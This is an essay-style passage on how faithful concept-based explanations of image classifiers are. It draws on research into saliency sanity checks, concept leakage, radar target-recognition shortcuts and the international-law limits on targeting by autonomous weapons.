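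Completeness can be high even when the model did not use the named concepts, because features that always appear together in the test images can substitute for one another. An intervention can separate these features by changing one without changing the others. For example, a person might overwrite a concept's value in a bottleneck model, or blur a region of the image to see whether an internal feature switches off, as VisionLogic does. Interventions are the best evidence of the three if they change only what they are meant to change.

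### Maps that hardly depend on the model

The classic demonstration that a plausible explanation can be false concerned saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so they had learned nothing about how the images relate to their real labels.

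Plain gradient maps passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which measures the influence of regions in the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two popular variants, barely changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values were scrambled almost at once, but the shape of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation, so someone judging by eye could have missed the difference. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without a trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures, and outlines look relevant to people whether or not a network used them.

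Researchers still use the check. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a necessary condition for any explanation method, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer built to be interpretable, whose maps changed greatly. A map can pass because it depends on the model and still misrepresent it. Outlines drawn by a separate model such as *SAM 3* would fail even this check, since randomising the classifier would not change them.

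People can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

### The pictures that define a concept

A concept vector depends on the example pictures as well as on the model. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much these pictures matter. They took one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two standard collections of labelled photographs called probe datasets.

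Of 123 units inside the network, 60 received very different names from the two collections. One unit was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. The researchers also trained two concept activation vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each collection. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet the vectors recognised their concepts fairly well within their own collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from what each collection contains. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. A simple method that used Pascal listed "dog" among the main concepts behind "corn field".

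Two teams testing the same targeting model could therefore report different reasons for the label "missile launcher" if one used parade photographs and the other used drone footage, and each team's vectors might still pass its own checks. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the model's training data. A buyer can follow this advice only if the manufacturer discloses that data.

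They also found that concepts are often harder to recognise than the classes they are meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network first detected the bathtub and then used it to classify the scene as a bathroom. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured difficulty using features from a different network. Still, the same doubt applies to a blurred infrared image in which a vehicle's overall shape is easier to make out than its launch tube.

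### Leakage

A concept bottleneck model seems to avoid these problems, since its answer comes from the concept values alone. But those values can carry more than their names suggest, which researchers call *leakage*. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define its main form as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells someone about another. The inequality means that the model's value for a concept, Ĉᵢ, reveals more about the label Y than the true concept Cᵢ does. A concept's value can also leak information about other concepts.

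In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the knee X-rays from Koh and colleagues to train models with only one concept in the bottleneck. For one of the ten concepts, a predictor given the concept's true value graded arthritis with an error of 0.80. A bottleneck model that learned that concept and the grade together had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. Models that learned the concept first, without using the grades, had errors of 0.75 and 0.79. The jointly trained model had evidently encoded information about the grade in a number that was supposed to describe one feature of the knee.

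But learning the concepts first does not always prevent leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a test using concepts that should have been useless. A model had to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even, and its only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers had removed every four and five from the data, so the right value for both concepts was always "no". A second network that saw only the two concept scores should have been right half the time, but was right 69% of the time. This happened because a score also reflects how closely an image resembles the digit. For "is a four", a nine might score 0.10 and a one 0.01, and the second network can learn to use the difference.

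An obvious remedy is to round each value to yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses models that do this, but Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (October 2026) show in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that rounding works only in some conditions. They audited models trained on the standard collection of 200 bird species. One was a concept embedding model, a popular variant that displays a score for each concept but calculates its answer from a longer list of hidden numbers behind each score. It identified 76.9% of birds correctly. Using the displayed scores alone, the auditors could recover the species for 69.7% of birds, and rounding the scores to yes or no reduced this only slightly, to 69.5%.

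Rounding did so little because Koh and colleagues' majority vote gave every bird of a species the same list of concepts, which means even a list of yeses and noes can act as a code for the species. When the auditors used the original labels for individual photographs instead, the model identified 67.5% of birds. Accuracy was 52.2% with the displayed scores, 38.8% with the rounded scores and 37.5% with the true concept labels. This makes it hard to attribute the rest of the model's accuracy to the displayed concepts, although the true labels are noisy, so 37.5% isn't an upper limit.

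Parisini and colleagues argue that a clinician cannot properly supervise a leaky model. They imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade, but whose values for those concepts also encode hidden evidence of metastasis. If the clinician corrects the grade, she unknowingly changes the evidence about metastasis too. An operator who corrects the value for "camouflage" in a leaky targeting model would likewise change other evidence without knowing it.

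### The right concept from the wrong place

The most damaging finding for region-grounded explanations is that bottleneck models often predict a concept from a part of the image where it isn't. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for individual concepts and found that the prediction of "leg colour" did not depend on the bird's leg, while that of "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also reports that concepts did not map to distinct regions, however the models were trained. Saliency maps are unreliable evidence, as the sanity checks showed, so later researchers covered up parts of the image instead.

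In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of birds in images. A concept's score changed by 0.113 on average when they hid the part it referred to, and by 0.107 when they hid an unrelated part. A model could still predict the tail's colour when the tail was hidden, because it inferred the colour from the head and body. The gap was wider in everyday scenes with objects such as bowls and spoons, at 0.144 against 0.095. They also found that models distinguished concepts better after training on more varied combinations of them. A developer of a targeting system could apply this by including many camouflaged civilian lorries and plain army ones in the training images.

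Models that get their concepts from language models or CLIP instead of human labels have done no better. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) deleted the region belonging to each concept. The scores of earlier models of this type kept 87–90% of their value, according to Saralajew and colleagues.

In the 2026 audit, researchers looked for the cause by building a model that scores each concept from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which let them trace every score exactly without a saliency map. They counted how often the decisive patch lay near the correct body part. When the model had learned from the majority-vote labels, the figure was 80% for head concepts and 18% for body concepts. The head is the easiest way to tell species apart, and the species determined every concept label in this set. When the model had learned from labels for individual photographs, the figures were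 59% and 46%, though still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

On the bird photographs, models matched the majority-vote labels about 95% of the time, although those labels agreed with what annotators saw in individual photographs only 82% of the time. The models could match the labels so often only by predicting what was typical of a species, including features that the photograph did not show. Similarly, if majority-vote labels called every army lorry camouflaged, a model could predict camouflage from the shape of the cab, and the concept would still appear highly accurate in tests.

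The auditors then blurred the relevant body part. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.017 more than blurring a random patch did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. An operator watching a display like this would see the label change while the stated reasons stayed almost the same.

### Transformers, sparse autoencoders and language

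Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Recent work on vision transformers often relies on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested this method on a version of CLIP. One feature that they called "despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but a frowning face and spilled pills elsewhere in the picture had together caused it to activate.

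To check such cases, they inserted patches of the original image into a blank one, in order of either activity or estimated causal influence. Ordering by causal influence restored the features much better. They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. In early layers, the active patch was nearly always a good guide to the cause, but in layer 22 it was misleading for about 14% of features. Layers this late tend to contain the abstract features that are most useful to name in an explanation, such as "knight in armour". A region-grounded explanation that outlined the most active patch would have marked the floor.

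Choosing a good name is a separate difficulty. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model guess a feature's meaning from captions of image patches, then use that guess to predict where the feature would be active in other images. The resulting score, which they validated in a user study, did not correlate with the usual measures of how interpretable such features are, and those measures did not correlate with one another. A manufacturer could presumably choose whichever measure gave its product the best score.

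More encouragingly, *ConEx* scored better than earlier saliency and concept methods on deletion and insertion tests, for both transformers and convolutional networks. This is good evidence that the field is improving, but a method can outperform earlier ones and still leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained. Average scores can also hide differences between concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) audited explanations of medical images from two models. Those from the segmentation model were often more faithful for lesions, while those from the vision-language model were particularly consistent for blood vessels. The paper recommends auditing each concept separately, which would apply equally to "gun barrel" and "camouflage".

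### Rudin's argument and the reply from accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that serious decisions call for interpretable models, whose actual calculation people can follow. A post hoc explanation is a simpler account of a complicated model. In practice it must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. Even if an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Rudin denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful and developers keep refining them.

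The first step of this argument overlooks that an explanation can be partial without being false. For example, "Erasing the camouflage would have changed the label" may be exactly true of a model even though no sentence could replace that model. But its truth depends on the erasure removing only the camouflage, which is hard to establish, so a weaker form of Rudin's worry remains.

Her critics' strongest reply is about accuracy. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model lost some accuracy on birds even with 112 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga tried a harder and more realistic case with only 22 concepts, in which a bottleneck model trained to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of birds and a hybrid with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3%. He argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, so some leakage is necessary for a model to be useful. This reply is serious because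 a less accurate classifier could lead to civilian deaths in targeting.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that leakage can be benign. During training, he penalised the hybrid for wrong answers it gave after the true concepts had been filled in, which encouraged it to keep the named concepts separate from the rest. Human corrections then improved its answers. Of the five values with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 matched those in the leak-free model, about as many as two leak-free models shared. Without the penalty, the average was 2.0.

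This shows that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly, but not that those concepts account for its answers. Given the accuracy figures, the hybrid must have been right and the leak-free model wrong on at least a quarter of the birds. For most of those birds, the hybrid probably got the deciding information from the 500 unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with the same concepts explains no more. That is fair as long as the user knows how much the explanation leaves out.

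A model may be able to stay accurate while keeping its calculation visible. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a model that learns its own concepts and lets a user see how much each one contributes to the final score and trace it back to the image. The model remained competitive on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. This supports Rudin on accuracy, though people still have to work out what the learned concepts mean.

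### What a missing 20% could hide

In the earlier invented example, five concepts and a constant determined a lorry's score exactly. Suppose instead that a post hoc method extracts the same concepts and weights from an ordinary classifier, and that they explain 80% of the variance in its scores on a set of test images. If the variance is 5.0, the concepts explain 4.0 and leave 1.0 unexplained.

The missing part might consist of many tiny influences that rarely matter. It might also be a single large one. Suppose the classifier adds 2.5 to the score whenever a lorry stands on a dirt track, which happens in one test image in five, regardless of the five concepts. The explanation's constant absorbs the average effect of 0.5. The real score is then 2.0 higher than the concepts suggest on a track and 0.5 lower elsewhere. The variance of this error is

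0.2 × 2.0² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 1.0

which is exactly the missing 20%. The table shows the consequences, with a score above zero meaning "army".

| Vehicle | Score according to the concepts | Real score off the track | Real score on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry from the earlier example | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.3 |
| The same lorry with the camouflage erased | −0.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Farm lorry with a canvas cover and off-road tyres, no camouflage or hatch | −0.7 | −1.2 | +1.3 |

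When the farm lorry is on a track, the model labels it "army" with a score of 0.79. The explanation lists the canvas cover and the tyres as the main reasons. The lorry does have both, and the explanation may outline them perfectly. But it doesn't list the track, even though the model would have labelled the lorry "civilian" without it.

The software could catch this case by comparing the two scores for each image and warning the operator when they differ, as they do here by 2.0, but the warning would not show her what was missing. The comparison would not help if every camouflaged lorry in the test images had stood on a track and no other lorry had. The concepts might then have reproduced nearly all of the score, and the error would have appeared only when the model mistook a farmer's vehicle on a track for a camouflaged lorry. This is a realistic danger, since some classifiers of military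 vehicles in radar images have relied on the background.

### Which tests an unfaithful explanation fails

An unfaithful explanation most clearly fails the **anticipation** test, one of the five drawn from law and policy. A commander who believed the list above would expect the system to spare farm lorries without camouflage and would have no reason to keep it away from dirt tracks.

It also fails **reconstruction**. A log of the displayed concepts would accurately record what the officer saw, but investigators relying on it would look for a fault in how the model handles canvas. They could find the real cause only by experimenting on the exact version of the model with the original image, so both would have to be kept.

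It fails **answerability** because the officer was not in a position to know what she was doing, which is the reason Baum and colleagues gave.

The effect on **judgement** depends on how she uses the explanation. An accurate outline of a launch tube can direct her attention to something she can verify herself, whether or not the model used it. But an unfaithful explanation doesn't support the label, and it does harm if it makes her more confident in the label.

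**Intervention** depends least on faithfulness, because a working stop control stops the system whatever the screen displays. Correcting the system through its concepts, however, requires the explanation to be faithful. In the dirt track example, an operator who realised that the "camouflage" was a shadow would expect removing that concept to change the label, but the classifier would still have output "army".

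## What automatic target recognition has shown in the field

Engineers have struggled for decades with errors like the one in the invented example of the farm lorry on the dirt track. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data such as radar or infrared images. Its forerunners date from the early 1960s. Its history provides evidence on whether recognition that passes its tests also works in the field, and whether explaining which features led to an answer would reveal a failure.

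### Templates, silhouettes and rules

In template matching, the simplest method, software stores a picture of an object, compares it with each part of a new image and reports the closest match. Cruise missiles have used a related technique to navigate. According to *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), a study for the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, the missile measures the height of the ground along its path and compares this profile with stored ones to correct its position. Matching is easier because the terrain stays in place. Vehicles turn, warm up, cool down and park under trees, so a stored picture of one soon stops matching.

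Bhanu's 1986 survey, also titled *Automatic Target Recognition*, described the statistical classifiers that engineers were using on infrared images. The software filtered out noise and looked for spots that contrasted with their surroundings. It separated each spot from the background and calculated numbers that described the shape of its silhouette. A classifier then compared these numbers with those of known targets and might, for example, choose the class of the most similar targets.

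An engineer could inspect every step of these systems, and might notice that a silhouette was missing the cold half of a partly heated ship, but the systems were still not dependable. Bhanu reported good classification on very small sets of test images without countermeasures, but only partial success and many false alarms in practice. The same target looked different from one image to the next, and other objects had the same shape as real targets. The software also made little use of context. One comparison of methods for separating targets from their background used just 51 images.

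Bhanu hoped that artificial intelligence, which then mostly meant written rules, would supply the missing context. One system used if-then rules to match radar features against the known sizes and shapes of ships. Another design had separate modules for edges, texture and other features, which wrote their results to a shared "blackboard". A person could presumably have read the blackboard to see how the system had reached a conclusion. Bhanu already wanted to know how such a system would perform near the limits of its knowledge, and whether it could recognise when an image was beyond its abilities.

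A decade later, Ratches et al., in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, still considered acceptable autonomous operation unattainable for the military. They described a less ambitious goal, aided target recognition, in which software assists a person.

### Predicting the parts of a vehicle

In the 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force tried a different approach in a programme called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). It used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into an image of the ground. SAR works at night and through cloud, but its images look little like photographs. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, surrounded by speckled ground echoes that engineers call clutter.

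The MSTAR system stored three-dimensional computer models of vehicles and used them to predict what the radar image should look like. Diemunsch and Wissinger (1998) describe its hypothesis-and-test procedure in *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition*.

1. A search module proposes a hypothesis, such as "a T-72 tank facing north-east".
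2. A predictor calculates the radar features that this tank would produce from that direction.
3. Another module extracts the features that are actually in the image.
4. A matching module compares the two sets, and the search module uses the result to choose the next hypothesis.

The predictor could also trace each predicted feature back to the computer model. Keydel, Williams and colleagues (1999) explain in *Reasoning support and uncertainty prediction in model-based vision SAR ATR* that this allowed the system to score a hypothesis component by component. In principle, an analyst could have learned that the expected echoes from the hull and turret were present but those from the gun barrel were missing.

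This is close to a region-grounded concept explanation, and better in one respect, because the component scores were part of the matching itself and nobody had to work out afterwards which features the system had used. But the scores measured only how well an object fitted a stored model. A vehicle with no stored model might still fit the hull and wheels of a different vehicle's model.

According to *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996), another key advantage of the approach is that it can handle many targets and situations without retraining, because the system can adjust its predictions to a new situation. Methods that compare an image with measured examples are limited to the situations in their library.

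In 2005, automatic target recognition (ATR) was still far from dependable. The Air Force board found that no "silver bullet" would dramatically improve it in the near term, and expected it to perform even worse when an enemy used camouflage and deception. The board was judging ATR as a whole, so its findings don't show that component scores were useless. But engineers had known for several years how to trace a match to a vehicle's parts, and this had not been enough to make ATR reliable in the field.

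### The MSTAR benchmark

The programme's name is now used mainly for a public dataset of radar images of ten vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, developers train a classifier on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. Both sets show the same vehicles on similar flat grassland.

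Deep networks are more accurate than the 1990s system and now score about 99% on this test. They learn their own features from the pixels, so they don't need a computer model of each vehicle. But this also means engineers can't explain a result by tracing an echo to such a model, as they could with the older system.

Some of the gain came from background clutter rather than the vehicles. In 2004, years before deep networks took over, Schumacher and Rosenbach showed that several ATR methods scored highly by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared, as Shaya (2026) recounts in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* Later researchers trained a network on the clutter alone, and it was right more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Another team started with a trained network that was right 98% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 27% when they masked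 the vehicle and to 33% when they removed the clutter.

Masking an image after training can cause errors simply because the result looks unusual, a problem shared by the blurring tests for concept explanations. Shaya avoided this by training separate networks on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blacked out, and on images with everything outside a square blacked out. He also used a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

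| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle square only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10.0 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

In the MSTAR background test, a black square covered everything except a frame 16 pixels wide around the edge of the image. The network still identified the vehicle correctly almost three-quarters of the time.

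This result shows that the clutter contains enough information to separate the classes, but not that a network uses the clutter when the vehicle is also visible. The results on new scenes are better evidence of that, because hiding most of the background raised accuracy by eight percentage points. The background had helped the network classify vehicles in the training scenes but made it less accurate elsewhere. The true effect may be larger, because the vehicle square measured 80 by 80 pixels and the typical vehicle's bounding box only 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the "vehicle" input was still background.

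The network in the last row correctly classified 96.8% of images held back from its training scenes, but only 22.8% of images from new scenes. The split was deliberately hard, with training on two simple scenes and testing on three cluttered ones, but a buyer who saw only the 96.8% figure would have had no warning of the drop. This problem is called distribution shift, which means that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained and tested on.

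Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It did about as well as the first network on whole images from familiar scenes, but was four to six points more accurate when shown only the background. On new scenes its accuracy was 16.8%. Shaya suggests that such pretraining may teach a model to represent terrain well, but he has not tested this.

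### How much the clutter counts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much trained networks relied on each part of an MSTAR image. They borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff fairly among the players. Here the players are three regions, the target (T), its shadow (H) and the clutter (C), and the payoff v is the network's score for the correct class when it receives only some of the regions. Faint noise replaces the others. The contribution of the clutter is

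φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,H) − v(H)] + ⅓[v(C,T,H) − v(T,H)]

Each bracket is the change in the score from adding the clutter to a particular set of regions. The weights average these changes over every order in which the three regions could be added.

Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. The network with the highest test accuracy (98.2%) also relied on clutter the most, with clutter contributing 50% and the vehicle 27%. These shares depend partly on the choice of noise, which was also unfamiliar to the networks, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But the result agrees with Shaya's, which came from a different method.

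Grass might seem an unlikely clue to the type of tank standing on it. Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and water content of vegetation can all affect its echoes. They also looked at the signal-to-clutter ratio,

SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean brightness of target / mean brightness of clutter)

which differed between vehicle types but was similar for the same type in the training and test images. A network could therefore use it to tell the types apart. When the researchers rescaled the clutter to make this ratio random within a narrow range, the clutter's contribution fell. Networks with many parameters still relied on the clutter, apparently because they had learned its texture.

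### What an explanation would reveal

An explanation that marked regions of the image would probably have exposed the reliance on clutter. Even someone who knows little about radar could be suspicious of a display that outlines a patch of grass as the reason for the label "T-72". In a 2018 study that Shaya cites, heat maps showed that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. The location was enough to reveal the problem in that case, and a name such as "grass" would have added little.

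Schumacher and Rosenbach found the shortcut by testing, and Shaya's background check takes only two extra training runs, as a supporter of the performance view could reply. But somebody has to suspect the background before running such a check. An explanation could raise that suspicion, and might do the same for a shortcut nobody has thought of yet.

Other radar cues would be much harder to show. The signal-to-clutter ratio compares a target's brightness with that of its background, so it isn't located in either region. Suppose a tank is on average four times as bright as the grass around it, which gives a ratio of 12 decibels. If dry weather halves the brightness of the grass, the ratio rises to 18 decibels, although the tank hasn't changed. A network that uses this ratio might then classify the tank as a different vehicle. An explanation that outlined the tank and listed "bright hull" would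 direct the operator's attention to the tank, when it was the grass that had changed.

Many radar features also lack an everyday name. A bright point may come from a corner where two metal plates meet, and may fade when the vehicle turns a few degrees. Engineers in the 1990s could trace such a point to a part of the vehicle because they had predicted it from a computer model. Someone naming a deep network's features today would have to guess the part from the radar image, or settle for a label such as "bright point, left rear", which gives an operator very little information.

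Several newer concept methods take their vocabulary from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. In Shaya's early tests, classifiers that used fixed features from CLIP, or from a radar version called SARCLIP, did much worse on MSTAR than networks trained for the task. The tests measured recognition rather than naming concepts, but they suggest that explanations in CLIP's terms would leave out much of what separates one vehicle from another on radar.

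Infrared images are easier to describe, since most people understand "hot engine", but the same vehicle can look different from one image to the next. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) lists the time of day, the season, rain, and whether the vehicle is moving or firing among the things that change its appearance. A tank that has been parked all night may not have a hot engine. An explanation could correctly report that the concept was absent, but the operator would still need to know how to interpret that absence in the early morning.

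Shaya's experiments with viewing angles exposed a failure that outlines would probably hide. With a fixed amount of training data, mean accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. He then imitated a realistic library with gaps, in which 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and the other ten had images only from an angle 45° away. Accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. The network labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 better-covered types.

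The network seems to have learned that anything seen from the new angle must be one of the vehicles it already knew from that angle. That cue is spread over the whole image, so an explanation has no single part to outline. The explanation might correctly mark a cab and wheels even though the network has named the wrong lorry. The network was right 69% of the time on the thirty types, so a user would have thought it fairly competent at that angle.

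Shaya's remedy is to have software compare the radar's angle, which is always known, with the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle, and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This doesn't involve explanations. For this kind of error, a warning that the system is outside its tested conditions would help an operator more than a list of features.

### Weapons that stayed within limits

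The Air Force board named only a few ATR systems that had entered service. They included the navigation aids in cruise missiles and the radar of the Apache Longbow helicopter, whose recognition system took more than ten years to develop. All had narrow objectives and had gone through repeated improvement.

The board did not think ATR was ready to release weapons autonomously, because it raised too many false alarms and identified too few targets correctly. It was much more positive about terminal guidance, in which a weapon uses ATR to find a target again at the end of its flight. By then a person has already chosen the target, and the weapon has only a small area to search.

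To see why the area matters so much, suppose a detector finds 90% of missile launchers and raises 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre (both numbers are invented).

| Search | Launchers present | Expected correct detections | Expected false alarms | Share of detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² around a launcher that a person has located | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 km² of countryside | 5 | 4.5 | 100 | about 4% |

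Both rows describe the same software, with the same ability to explain itself, and differ only in the task. The board described the same problem with a real system, the Global Hawk surveillance drone. At the drone's maximum rate of ground coverage, the false-alarm rates of radar ATR were up to a hundred times too high for wide-area screening.

Designers limited the type of target too. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, most older weapons that detected and struck targets by sensor were defensive. They often stayed in one place, near their operator, and had fixed target profiles. A weapon that stays in one place senses much the same background every day, which reduces distribution shift. A short period of operation also helps, because the scene has less time to change after someone has assessed it.

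Software that helps a person recognize targets also worked well under some conditions. Ratches, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported that aided recognition was useful when there was little clutter, and that it could cut the time people needed to find targets to roughly a tenth. It worked better from the air than from the ground. In more cluttered scenes, it could produce so many false alarms that operators switched it off. He also warned that almost any change in the target, its location or the background could change the software's output.

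This record is the best evidence for the performance view. Armed forces fielded imperfect recognition software by restricting the conditions in which it was used, without an explanation of each output. But the record supports restrictions more strongly than it supports testing, because tests had repeatedly made the software look better than it was. Ratches describes one reason. On simulated images, the software detected about as many targets as on real ones, but its false-alarm rate was very different, probably because the simulated backgrounds were unrealistic.

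A well-tested system could still change before it reached its users. The Air Force board described a programme that updated its sensor between development and production. Recognition then got worse because the expensive library of target images had come from the old sensor. Retesting on the final hardware was the obvious safeguard, and an explanation would have helped mainly in finding out afterwards what had gone wrong.

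Public sources show that designers kept these weapons within narrow limits, but it is much harder to tell how often the weapons still struck the wrong target. Ratches could not give precise performance figures because they were classified, and independent studies, such as Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), have to rely on open sources.

The limits have also been loosening. In 2022, Stop Killer Robots found that weapons with autonomous functions had become able to operate for longer, over larger areas and against more types of target, partly because of smaller parts and better batteries. The Air Force board had already noted in 2005 that high-value targets used to be large military vehicles in fields and forests, and now included pickup trucks and individual people in cities. The good record of a missile that looks for one known object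 in a small area is little evidence of how well a weapon would perform when searching a city for a pickup truck.

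## Whether legal categories can be read from an image

Pickup trucks are hard to classify legally as well as technically. Suppose a vision model recognised them perfectly, in both cities and fields, and faithfully listed the features it had used, such as an open bed, a four-door cab and a canvas cover. An officer would know that the object was a pickup, but not whether she could lawfully attack it, because that depends on who is using the truck and for what. The model could list the same features whether a militia was using the truck to move ammunition or a farmer was driving it to market.

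### What the definitions ask for

The main definitions are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but the ICRC regards the rules discussed here as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

Article 52(2) sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Every other object is civilian. A tank contributes by its nature. A hill may contribute by its location, a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel by its use while it houses troops.

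The table lists the main legal questions, starting with the one that depends most on appearance.

| Legal question | Rule in Additional Protocol I | What an image may show | What else the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object military by nature? | Article 52(2) | Tracks, a turret, a warship's hull | Whether destroying it still offers an advantage |
| Is it military by location, purpose or use? | Article 52(2); in doubt, an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes counts as civilian (52(3)) | A bridge, a hotel, a truck | Who is using it now and what the enemy intends |
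| Has a civilian lost protection? | Article 51(3): only while taking a direct part in hostilities; in doubt, a person counts as a civilian (50(1)) | Someone carrying a rifle or a crate | The person's intention, and how the act affects the fighting |
| Is a fighter out of combat? | Article 41: captured, clearly surrendering, or unable to fight because of wounds or sickness, and neither hostile nor trying to escape | Raised hands, a white cloth, a body on the ground | What the gesture means and whether the person can still fight |
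| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Article 51(5)(b), the rule of proportionality | People and houses in view | People indoors, later effects, and the value of the attack |

Even the first question cannot be answered from the image alone. An abandoned, burnt-out tank still has tracks and a turret, but destroying it may no longer offer any advantage.

### The case for a limit to objects military by nature

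In August 2026, before the expert group's final session in Geneva, the ICRC urged states in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The chair's December 2025 text included this restriction, but the July draft did not. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes.

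A bus is a military objective as long as it carries soldiers, so the person who activates the weapon may be right to treat it as one at that moment. But the weapon's sensors respond to features such as the bus's length and its row of windows, which stay the same when the soldiers get off and other passengers get on.

Part of the ICRC's argument is that a tank will probably still be a military objective when the weapon strikes, whereas a requisitioned bus may not be. Another part is that some military targets resemble civilian objects more than others do. In its position paper, the ICRC compares two weapons. One responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The other responds to utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, and civilians fleeing in similar trucks could easily trigger it.

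Testers can use concept explanations to check whether a model recognises tanks by their turrets or by the dirt tracks they stand on, which can help when different objects look alike. But the explanations can't reveal that a bus's use has changed over time, because the bus still looks the same.

A defence ministry could reasonably object that the restriction is too broad. If scouts have just watched soldiers board a bus, and the weapon is active for two minutes on the only road out, the bus has little time to return to civilian use. The ICRC itself claims only that the risk is significantly lower for objects that are military by nature. But the attack in this example is safer because people, not the recognition software, established how the bus was being used and limited the time and place. The scouts' information also becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches.

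### People as targets

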